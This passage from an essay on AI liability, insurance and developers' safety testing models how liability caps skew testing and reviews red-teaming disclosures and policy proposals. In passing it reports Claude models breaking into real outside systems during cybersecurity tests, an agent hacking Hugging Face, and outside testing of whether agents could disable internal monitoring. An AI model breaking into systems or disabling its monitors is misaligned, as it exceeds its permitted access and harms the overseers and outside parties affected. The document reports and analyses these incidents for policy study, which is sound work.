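200 · e^(−(100 − y)/25) + B · e^(−y/25).

Another week of testing removes about 4% of whichever loss it is spent on. The best division therefore leaves the two losses equal, since otherwise moving a week to the larger one would help. Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives

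y = 50 + 12.5 · ln(B/200).

The rare failure should get about 70 weeks of testing based on society's B of 1,000, but it gets about 33 because the developer's B is 50.

The division of testing that is best for society would leave an expected loss of about $61 million a year from each risk. The developer's division cuts the expected loss from common failures to $14 million but leaves $271 million from the rare one, more than doubling the total. If testing works by making the rare failure less likely, its yearly chance under the developer's division is about 1 in 3,700 instead of 1 in 16,500.

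The ceiling also gives the developer a reason to hire fewer testers. One more tester-week would be worth about $2.4 million to society if divided in the way best for society, but only $0.5 million to the developer if divided in the way best for the developer.

### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how many weeks the rare failure gets when one assumption changes.

| Change | Society's choice | Developer's choice |
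|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 33 |
| The ceiling is $10 billion | 70 | 13 |
| The ceiling is $200 billion | 70 | 50 |
| The rare failure has a 0.01% yearly chance | 41 | 4 |
| The rare failure has a 1% yearly chance | 99 | 61 |
| There are 200 tester-weeks | 120 | 83 |
| Testing for the rare failure works half as fast | 82 | 32 |
| The developer pays a quarter of the cost of common failures | 70 | 50 |

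A bigger budget doesn't close the gap. With 200 tester-weeks, the developer still spends 37 too few on testing for the rare failure. Halving the ceiling cuts that testing by about nine more weeks, whatever the budget.

The last row matters because developers may also escape much of the cost of common failures. Many users never sue over bad advice, and contracts can limit what business customers recover. A developer that pays for little of either kind of harm may divide its testing between them fairly well but test too little overall.

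If Anthropic's owners expected the rare failure to wipe out the company's $965 billion market value, they would choose to spend about 70 weeks testing for it, which is almost exactly the amount that would be best for society.

These results assume that each week of testing helps prevent either common failures or rare ones, but not both. In practice, testing whether users can talk a model out of its safeguards may help prevent both embarrassing answers and dangerous ones. When the two kinds of testing overlap more, it matters less how developers divide their time between them.

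### When testing only limits severity

Now suppose testing for the rare failure makes it less severe but no less likely. Society would still want 70 weeks of this testing, which would reduce the harm from $1 trillion to about $61 billion. The developer would gain nothing from those weeks, because it would still owe $50 billion.

The developer would need 75 weeks to reduce the harm to its ceiling, leaving only 25 weeks for common failures. Its expected losses would then be about $123 million a year, compared with $54 million if it ignored the rare failure. It therefore spends no time on limiting severity. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest derived the same all-or-nothing result for accidents in general. The developer would choose the 70 weeks that society would prefer only if its ceiling were above about $117 billion.

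### What developers have disclosed

Some testing methods can measure only common failures. OpenAI has tried to predict a model's behaviour before release by simulating its use. According to the notes to *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026), the work covered about 1.3 million conversations, and its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The method could measure only behaviour that occurs at least once in about 200,000 messages. Behaviour a thousand times rarer would still occur five times a day on a service handling a billion messages a day.

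For rarer dangers, developers rely more on people who try to cause them. Puresource News reports that testers in a bug bounty programme, which pays people to find flaws, spent over 1,000 hours on the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They found no universal jailbreak, a single method that generally defeats the safeguards. An Anthropic system card, a report on a model's tests, lists expert red-teaming for biological weapons and two uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. One trial concerned a virology protocol and the other a catastrophic scenario.

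Outsiders have also tested the systems AI companies use to monitor their internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work by one employee of METR, which evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, and one of Redwood Research, a safety group. The two testers could read OpenAI's internal code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They studied how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable the monitoring, and they found several new weaknesses. METR reports that one person also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic.

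Google's disclosed effort includes the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also took part. The pilot examined the risk that agents might operate inside a company without its permission.

| Type of harm | Developer | Disclosed effort |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted behaviour in ordinary use | OpenAI | About 1.3 million conversations |
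| Misuse that gets past safeguards | Anthropic | Over 1,000 hours of bug bounty work, plus outside red-teaming |
| Biological weapons | Anthropic | Expert red-teaming and two uplift trials |
| Agents that evade monitoring | Anthropic | One outside tester for three weeks |
| Agents that evade monitoring | OpenAI | Two outside testers for three weeks |
| Agents operating without permission | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | A pilot assessment covering one month |

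At 40 hours a week, the bug bounty work comes to about 25 tester-weeks. The outside tests of monitoring took three tester-weeks at Anthropic and six at OpenAI. These are small amounts of testing for companies of this size, but their own staff may have done much more.

The table is better evidence of what developers choose or have to report than of how they divide their testing. Most of its rows concern rare, severe harms, which seems to contradict the ceiling hypothesis, but developers have more reason to publish this work. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks. A team that checks whether a chatbot gives correct tax advice has less reason to publish its hours.

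### Safety's share of computing power

Anthropic has published one figure that comes closer to a budget. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate computing power, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own use. Safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development took about 12%.

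The 6% figure covers one week and relies on Anthropic's own definition of safety work. It leaves out salaries, which may matter more than computing power for expert red-teaming. It also doesn't separate common failures from rare ones. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably could count as safety work and also please customers, so a developer could double its safety share without doing anything more about catastrophes.

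To test the ceiling hypothesis, researchers would need data on the staff hours and computing power that developers devote to each type of harm, with separate figures for prevention and containment. They would also need to know which tests led a developer to delay or change a model. Kierans and colleagues argue that many developers' testing procedures are too opaque for outsiders to verify safety claims or assign liability after an accident. This may weaken liability, because victims would struggle to prove that a developer had skipped a reasonable test.

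Even evaluators with good access can't publish all they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. That concern is fair, but the removal means the public has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

### Preventing and containing misbehaviour

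Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) allows a rough comparison of work on probability with work on severity. Its longest argument concerns misalignment, broadly a model acting on aims its developer would reject. Anthropic breaks the risk into the chance that misalignment occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop.

The report's main argument devotes about 26 pages to whether Anthropic's models are dangerous or misaligned and about 10 to whether safeguards would stop the harm. Less than a page covers severe misalignment that is widespread and unknown to Anthropic. Page counts are a crude measure, and an appendix adds several pages on monitoring. Some safeguards also stop an accident before it does any harm, so they reduce its probability as well as its severity. Still, the balance matches what the ceiling hypothesis predicts.

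Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, challenges that short passage's conclusion that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz reasons that if a model were broadly misaligned and Anthropic had failed to notice, the safeguards would probably have failed too. The objection is strong for safeguards that depend on noticing bad behaviour, but weaker for physical or technical barriers that work whether or not anyone suspects the model.

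A failure can go undetected for months, as one did at Anthropic. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found a fourth in August, while gathering records for METR. That incident dated from January. If a model had been doing serious damage, a seven-month delay could have made it much worse.

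### METR's review of Anthropic's case

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but it thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

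If the risk is low because the models are limited, it can rise as models become more capable, even if Anthropic tests as much as before. The review therefore gives little assurance that the current level of effort will be enough for later models.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Later, in October, Anthropic gave six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, with no veto over their risk analysis, according to Akinai (2026) in Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

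METR's reviews of another section, on the risk of AI automating research, follow a similar pattern. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February edition, concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

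A developer with unlimited liability would also struggle to measure rare, severe failures, so weak evidence doesn't prove that a liability cap has led Anthropic to underspend on them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, Anthropic's tests for the most serious dangers have shifted from formal scores towards judgment because models keep reaching the top of the scale.

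### Lawsuits over chatbots and minors

AI companies have introduced some safeguards soon after being sued. In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company announced new protections for minors the same week. A year later, with more lawsuits pending, it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, which introduced parental controls about a month later.

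These cases fit the hypothesis, because the harm is identifiable, the victims' families can sue, and a large developer could pay the damages in full. But no court had ordered either company to pay when it made these changes. Both companies were also under pressure from news coverage, and by late 2025 federal regulators were investigating chatbots and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. OpenAI may also have been working on parental controls already. The timing suggests lawsuits, or the publicity they bring, can speed up safeguards, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the threat of damages.

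### Precautions taken without a judgment

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. No court had found Anthropic liable for a cyberattack. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to a critic in which Amodei lists the delayed release among decisions that hurt the company commercially and made its models safer.

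The restriction is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it first seems. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would be severe, but Anthropic could have paid for the damage in full, so it had a financial reason to prevent one. A ceiling on what the company would pay should matter much more for an engineered epidemic, which could cause trillions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic's biological safeguards are better evidence for this reason. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with filters that send some requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older, weaker model. Early data showed that up to 5% of sessions triggered the switch, according to Puresource News. Customers who pay for the new model and get the old one may complain or leave. Anthropic accepted that risk partly to prevent a disaster it could never fully pay for.

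The August report is also evidence against the hypothesis. It analyses misalignment, automated research and biological and chemical weapons, but Mowshowitz criticises it for leaving cyberattacks out of its main threats. A company guided by the most it could pay would prioritise cyberattacks instead, because it could cover the damage from most of them but not from an epidemic or a loss of control over AI. Anthropic does test hacking ability separately, and its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes internal and external red-teaming of the safeguards against hacking.

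Developers also reacted strongly to incidents that did little damage. After finding its fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI said in August that it would slow its model development after one of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The damages either company might owe for these incidents were probably far smaller than the cost of slowing down.

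### Other explanations

Reputation could explain much of this. A developer whose agent breaks into other companies may lose customers even if it never pays damages. But Trout expects a serious AI accident to hurt the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Concern for reputation may therefore do more to prevent scandals that customers blame on one company than accidents that hurt the whole industry.

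Developers have a commercial reason to test for common failures, because customers notice when a model invents a source or deletes a file and can switch to another. Customers have less reason to pay for testing that protects strangers from an epidemic. Developers would therefore favour common failures even without a limit on their liability, so a large budget for common failures would not by itself support the hypothesis that such limits shift spending away from rare ones.

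Competition could have the same effect. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 to join METR, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that every leading developer underinvests in safety because falling behind would be too damaging. Developers may also underinvest because rivals can copy safety research they paid for, such as a better way of containing agents. Both problems would remain even if every developer could pay for any disaster it caused, although higher liability would make delay more attractive.

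Regulation gives developers another reason to study rare disasters. SB 53 requires them to report on catastrophic risk whether or not they could pay for the damage. Anthropic supported that law and says it argued for a stronger version, so it is hard to tell whether the company studies rare disasters because of the law or because of its own beliefs.

The beliefs of founders and staff probably explain the most costly voluntary precautions. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's founders will largely control the company through a special class of share, which lets them spend on safety even if other shareholders object. But he also thinks the company's prospectus plays down its willingness to pay for safety, and notes that the company plans to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't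 show that the risk was under control. Amodei replied that the change was necessary for flexibility.

Differences between developers also suggest that their beliefs matter. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, Elon Musk has said that his company xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. xAI and Anthropic operate under much the same liability law, so the law alone can't explain why they organise safety so differently. Their different assets and customers may also be part of the explanation. The lack of a separate department doesn't show how much testing xAI does.

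### Evidence linking liability to testing

The arguments that connect liability to AI developers' testing rest on theory and evidence from other industries, not on measurements of how testing changed when liability did. Trout applies economic models and the records of insurers to AI. Kierans and colleagues draw on nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Neither approach can show how many tester-weeks a developer would move between common and rare failures if its liability cap rose.

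A better test would follow several developers through a change in law that raised liability for some more than others, as Akey and Appel did with chemical plants. Researchers would need each developer's testing hours, broken down by type of harm and recorded before the change, because a company might relabel existing work afterwards. They could then check whether the developers whose liability rose most shifted testing towards disasters they could not previously have paid for. Data on containment would be especially useful, since customers and lawsuits over common failures give developers little reason to invest in it.

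## Proposals for AI liability and insurance, tested against the record

Most proposals for AI liability and insurance would give developers more reason to make a catastrophe less likely. Few would reward a developer for limiting the harm from a disaster it couldn't fully pay for, and some would give it a reason to hide its mistakes. Nobody appears to have tried these proposals on AI developers, so the evidence comes from other industries. If a disaster left no one able to pay or sue, only measures that take effect beforehand would help, such as safety rules, a government charge for the risk, or damages for an earlier near-miss.

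### Strict liability without a cap

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* in July 2026 as a model for American states. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable, with no cap, if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a major failure of critical infrastructure. The Illinois immunity bill would have ended a developer's liability at similar thresholds.

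The model bill mainly responds to legal doubt. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the developer has access to the evidence about design and testing. Under the bill, victims would not have to prove negligence, and a developer could not avoid liability by showing that its AI model had acted on its own.

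This could give a developer a much stronger financial reason to reduce the harm from disasters it can afford to pay for. The developer in the earlier example, with an even chance of losing in court and a fifth of the blame, would expect to pay the full cost of a $10 billion disaster instead of a tenth of it. Halving the harm would then save it $5 billion instead of $500 million.

For a $1 trillion disaster, the bill could weaken a developer's incentive to limit severity. Suppose the developer has $131 billion, about what Anthropic had on hand. Under the existing rules, its share of the harm would be a fifth, or $200 billion, which would bankrupt it, and its expected loss would be about $66 billion. Halving the harm would cut its share to $100 billion, which it could pay, and its expected loss to $50 billion. Under the bill, it would lose all $131 billion either way, so halving the harm would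 save it nothing. The bill would still roughly double its incentive to prevent the disaster.

Strict liability may have led some chemical companies to hand dangerous work to small firms. The bill guards against this by keeping developers liable when thinly funded customers deploy their models, and by voiding contracts that pass the cost to those customers. In the oil-shipping example, this would be like making the oil company certain to pay for its carrier's spill. The bill also covers anyone with day-to-day control over a developer's training, testing or releases. A parent company that left those decisions to its subsidiary might still escape liability, as parents of polluting subsidiaries can. Publishers of open models would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release, although copies of the weights could circulate for much longer.

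In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Weil (2024) responds to critics who worry that strict liability would discourage useful AI. He argues that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can directly subsidise projects with wide public benefits. He adds that strict liability rewards developers for finding new precautions, whereas negligence requires only established ones. This is an advantage in AI, where few precautions are established. But the bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or any minimum level of assets, so it would do little about small firms that can't pay damages.

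### A cap with compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes rules modelled on those for nuclear power. A frontier AI developer would be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a cap, would have to carry insurance, and would be the only party victims could sue. Trout expects the cap and the exclusive liability to make insurance affordable, as they do for reactors.

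Insurance would also address developers' excessive optimism. Developers that most underestimate the danger may be the most successful, because they move fastest. A premium makes them pay for the risk now, even if they believe it is small.

A cap seems likely to weaken a firm's incentive to take care, but Trout argues that the firm's assets already limit its liability. A cap set well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore be an improvement. The improvement comes entirely from the insurance, because a higher cap alone doesn't increase what a poor firm can pay. The result also depends on how rich the firm is. The table shows the most that victims could collect if the law capped liability at $25 billion and required $20 billion of insurance.

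| Developer's assets | No cap and no insurance | Cap and compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| $131 billion | $131 billion | $25 billion |

The same law would increase the money available to pay claims against the small developer fivefold and cut the large developer's exposure by four-fifths. A cap of $200 billion would avoid the cut, but insurers could not cover most of it. In the 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, Trout estimates that no company has more than about $20 billion in total property and liability cover, and treats this as the practical limit. That much insurance would raise the money available to pay claims against the large developer from $131 billion to only $151 billion.

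Trout also suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would only lead developers to reduce their activity, not to take more care. The paper gives no measurements for this. In the earlier example of a developer dividing 100 tester-weeks, raising the cap from $200 billion to $1 trillion increased testing for the rare failure from 50 tester-weeks to 70. That model may be wrong too, but it shows that the claim depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra precaution shrinks.

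The nuclear record supports parts of this design. Reactor insurers inspect plants and vary their premiums, though most of the money available for claims now comes from the operators' shared layer. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves. This is a strong objection to a low cap, but a weaker one to a cap higher than any developer could pay, because such a cap would remove little of a developer's real exposure.

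### A mutual insurer for a few developers

By 2025, Trout no longer thought limited assets were the industry's main problem, a conclusion that "came as a surprise". Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. The paper puts more weight on the race for market share, overconfidence, and safety research that rivals can copy. Larger damages might not solve these problems.

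The paper compares two insurance mandates. Under the worse one, many AI companies would need policies of about $100 million for a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could and wait to learn the risk from claims. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurance companies they own), so no outsider would examine their work.

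The better mandate would cover only the few most advanced developers and only named catastrophes. Each developer would need a policy of about $2 billion or more, without the usual exclusions for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Policies from captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure, would not count. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers didn't.

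*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) develops the idea of a mutual that would enforce standards, review incidents and fund shared safety research. It criticises the courts because most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

All three authors have a commercial interest in AI insurance through the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Dattani co-founded the company, according to NBC News' *Insurance companies are trying to avoid big payouts by making AI safer*. AIUC promotes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, alongside its insurance (Fortune, 2025). Trout joined AIUC after finishing the research for the 2025 paper, according to Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026).

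The best evidence for a mutual comes from the nuclear operators' own inspection body, INPO. Trout cites a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO then took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Peer pressure can evidently be powerful, but INPO could also appeal to a regulator with the power to close the plant. AI developers in the United States have no equivalent regulator.

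The mutual would also have little money at stake compared with the harm. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and would use up a $2 billion policy. A containment method that halved the chance would be worth $500 million a year to society but only $1 million a year to the mutual. A method that cut the harm to $100 billion would save the mutual nothing, because it would still pay out the full $2 billion. The mutual might still do more than its own finances justify, because its members would want to protect the industry's reputation.

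Another proposal, from an article in the legal publication Lawfare, would make frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. If five developers could pay $100 billion each, the containment method that halved the chance of disaster would be worth $250 million a year to the group. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how joint liability could lead rivals to monitor one another and form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. The reactor operators' shared layer works similarly. However, a disaster that turned customers or governments against AI could reduce every developer's ability to pay at the same time.

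Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can measure how careful an AI developer is. Trout agrees that this will be hard but argues that an insurer can require specific safeguards, and that even a crude premium based on a developer's size discourages it from expanding too fast. The argument about premiums is sound, but a premium based on size gives a developer no reason to be safer than a rival of the same size. A mutual might judge care better than an outside insurer if developers lent it engineers, as nuclear companies lend theirs to INPO.

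### Punitive damages for near-misses

Weil wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that showed it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would owe punitive damages based on the expected harm from that catastrophe.

In Weil's example, an AI system runs a drug trial and tricks or coerces people into joining. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

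In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the award to one victim is

S = N · (C_P / C_T) · (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, C_P is the victim's ordinary damages, and C_T is all the ordinary damages the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. E_P measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of E_P across all injuries. In the drug trial, N is $2 billion and C_P/C_T is 1%, so the award is $20 million if E_P/E_A is 1. If precautions against this injury reduced the catastrophic risk only half as much as the average, the award would fall to $10 million.

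The award depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The total would be $200 million at 0.02% and $20 billion at 2%. METR, with access to Anthropic's internal report, could not confidently rule out severe misalignment, so expert witnesses' estimates would probably differ by at least this factor of 100.

The example also assumes the near-miss was certain to happen. If the system had a 10% chance of harming the trial's participants, a $2 billion award would cost the developer an expected $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. The formula corrects for this because C_T is an expected amount, so it falls to $1 million. But the total award then rises to $20 billion, which could bankrupt a smaller developer.

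Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. The first point is right, but the second conflicts with Weil's own method, which requires experts to estimate the risk from what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the model. Experts can use the failure to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise the probability they assign.

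An important advantage of Weil's punitive damages over ordinary ones is that they would give developers a reason to make a catastrophe less severe. Doubling the damages for an explosion removed the gas plant owner's reason to build a buffer zone. Weil would instead impose punitive damages for small accidents and base them on the expected size of the large one, so a developer that reduced that size would owe less after a near-miss, provided the jury recognised the improvement.

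American law would have to change first. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the ordinary damages. In the drug trial, that multiple would be 200. An award may also come too late to prevent the next disaster. The first Boeing 737 MAX crash was a warning, but the second followed within five months, long before a trial could have finished. Weil accepts that the expectation of liability must deter companies, and therefore favours legislation over waiting for courts to develop the rule.

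Weil also concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers might learn to eliminate the warnings without reducing the underlying danger. The elasticities in the formula are meant to prevent this, but they are the hardest terms to estimate.

### Making insurers price imaginary disasters

Once a year, the US Treasury describes in detail a terrorist attack on the scale of those in September 2001 and requires all but the smallest relevant insurers to estimate what they would have to pay. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes the same exercise for AI.

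The 2026 exercise combines a hijacked cargo plane that destroys data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Insurers receive the crash coordinates and assume that the cloud service returns within a week. They calculate their losses, how much they would pay under their deductibles, and how much the government would pay. In one modelled attack on nuclear plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

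Such an exercise would help insurers and officials recognise a danger before it causes a loss. It might also reveal useful precautions, such as keeping hospital records on more than one cloud service. But it estimates the harm if an attack succeeds, not the chance that one will. An AI disaster that would cost insurers $50 billion has an expected cost of $500 million a year if its annual chance is 1 in 100, but $5 million if it is 1 in 10,000. The exercise also would not show which developer was more careful, so it would not by itself change any developer's costs.

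Carpenter and colleagues cite official reviews that found a stronger private market for terrorism insurance under the federal programme. The exercise can't explain all of that improvement, because the programme also requires insurers to offer the cover and pays most of their losses above a threshold. Insurers that have excluded AI losses from their policies could truthfully answer that an AI disaster would cost them very little, so the questions in an AI version would have to cover uninsured harm as well.

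AI disasters might also spread much further than the attacks in these exercises. The essay argues that much of the damage would resemble that from events insurers already study, such as epidemics and power failures, and that terrorism also seemed uninsurable in 2001. The approach seems worth trying even if the first estimates are poor, because it would cost little.

### Direct safety rules

A government can instead require precautions whether or not a developer could pay for a disaster. Governments have required airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors and launch companies to limit the risk to people on the ground. A rule may be the only way to get a precaution like the gas plant's buffer zone, which saves its owner nothing. A similar rule for AI could require developers to practise cutting off a rogue agent and show how long it takes.

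Weil objects that officials know less about frontier AI than developers do, so some rules will be too strict and others too weak. Rules are also better at spreading known precautions than at encouraging developers to discover new ones. Weil expects a developer facing full liability to take clearly worthwhile precautions without a rule. BP's skipped cement test suggests otherwise, but regulators didn't prevent that failure or the second 737 MAX crash either.

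Rules also need inspectors with a reason to be honest. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises plans to let developers choose the organisations that certify them. It argues for compulsory liability insurance instead and points to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay the claims. However, they can check those ratings against experience because car crashes are common, and AI catastrophes are too rare to allow the same check.

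Insurance can also support rules. Allen describes how insurers grade American communities on how strictly they enforce building codes and base prices on those grades, which encourages local governments to adopt the codes. Weil would use compulsory insurance as a kind of licence and require more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy its model unless it found an insurer or raised enough capital to cover itself.

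### How the designs compare

The table assumes that courts, insurers and regulators do their jobs reasonably well.

| Design | Reward for making a disaster less likely | Reward for making it less severe | Reward for candid reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability without a cap | Yes, but limited by the developer's assets | Only if the developer could pay for the remaining harm | Little, though admitting fault costs less than under negligence |
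| Capped liability with insurance | Yes, if premiums reflect care | Little for harm that stays above the cap | Little if reports raise premiums |
| Mutual with a narrow mandate | Yes, through inspections and peer pressure | Little for harm that stays above the policy limit | Yes, if members share reports in confidence |
| Punitive damages for near-misses | Yes, if juries can estimate the risk | Yes, on the same condition | No, a report could trigger a huge award |
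| Disaster-pricing exercises | Not directly | Not directly | Not directly |
| Direct safety rules | Yes, for the precautions required | Yes, for the precautions required | Only if the law penalises silence and inspectors can detect it |

The proposals are weakest on candour, and the records of fuel-tank and cyber insurance show how liability can discourage it. An article in Lawfare cites a 2015 study of data breaches in which the average company spent $1.07 million on legal costs, about six times what it spent notifying people. Punitive damages would make this much worse, because the near-misses most useful to report would also be the most expensive. Regular inspections and fines for concealment could help, as they probably did for Michigan's fuel tanks.

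Near-misses that hurt nobody are easier to report but fall outside Weil's scheme, which applies only when a victim has a claim. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records. A mutual or a regulator could require every developer to run such searches and share the results, even if nobody has sued.

### When nobody can pay or sue

Under most of these designs, the victims of a $1 trillion disaster would go largely uncompensated. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes federal reinsurance above private policies and an industry pool. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Both would bring in more money, but they would affect how careful a developer was only through the price it paid for the cover beforehand.

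The punitive damages Weil proposes could make a developer pay for the risk of human extinction, which ordinary liability can't do, but only after a near-miss. Even then, the award might be more than the developer could pay. If 8 billion lives are valued at $10 million each, a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction would justify an award of $80 billion.

Trout suggests that the government act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers a premium, whether or not an accident happens, for risks that private insurers can't cover. For extinction risk, the premium would in effect be a tax, and the government could spend the money on safety research. If the charge fell whenever a developer reduced the expected harm, it would reward both kinds of precaution. Weil thinks a tax on AI risk would be hard to set, because nobody can easily tell how much a particular decision adds to the danger. A badly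 set charge could penalise useful work or make a reckless developer think it had paid for the right to continue.

Safety rules can also work when the developer couldn't pay damages or no victim would survive to sue, but only if the regulator knows which precautions are effective. Weil argues that no set of rules could make arbitrarily capable AI safe, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. A country acting alone could not impose such a ban, and its courts would also struggle to collect damages from a developer abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce one another's judgments, but doubts that it is politically feasible.
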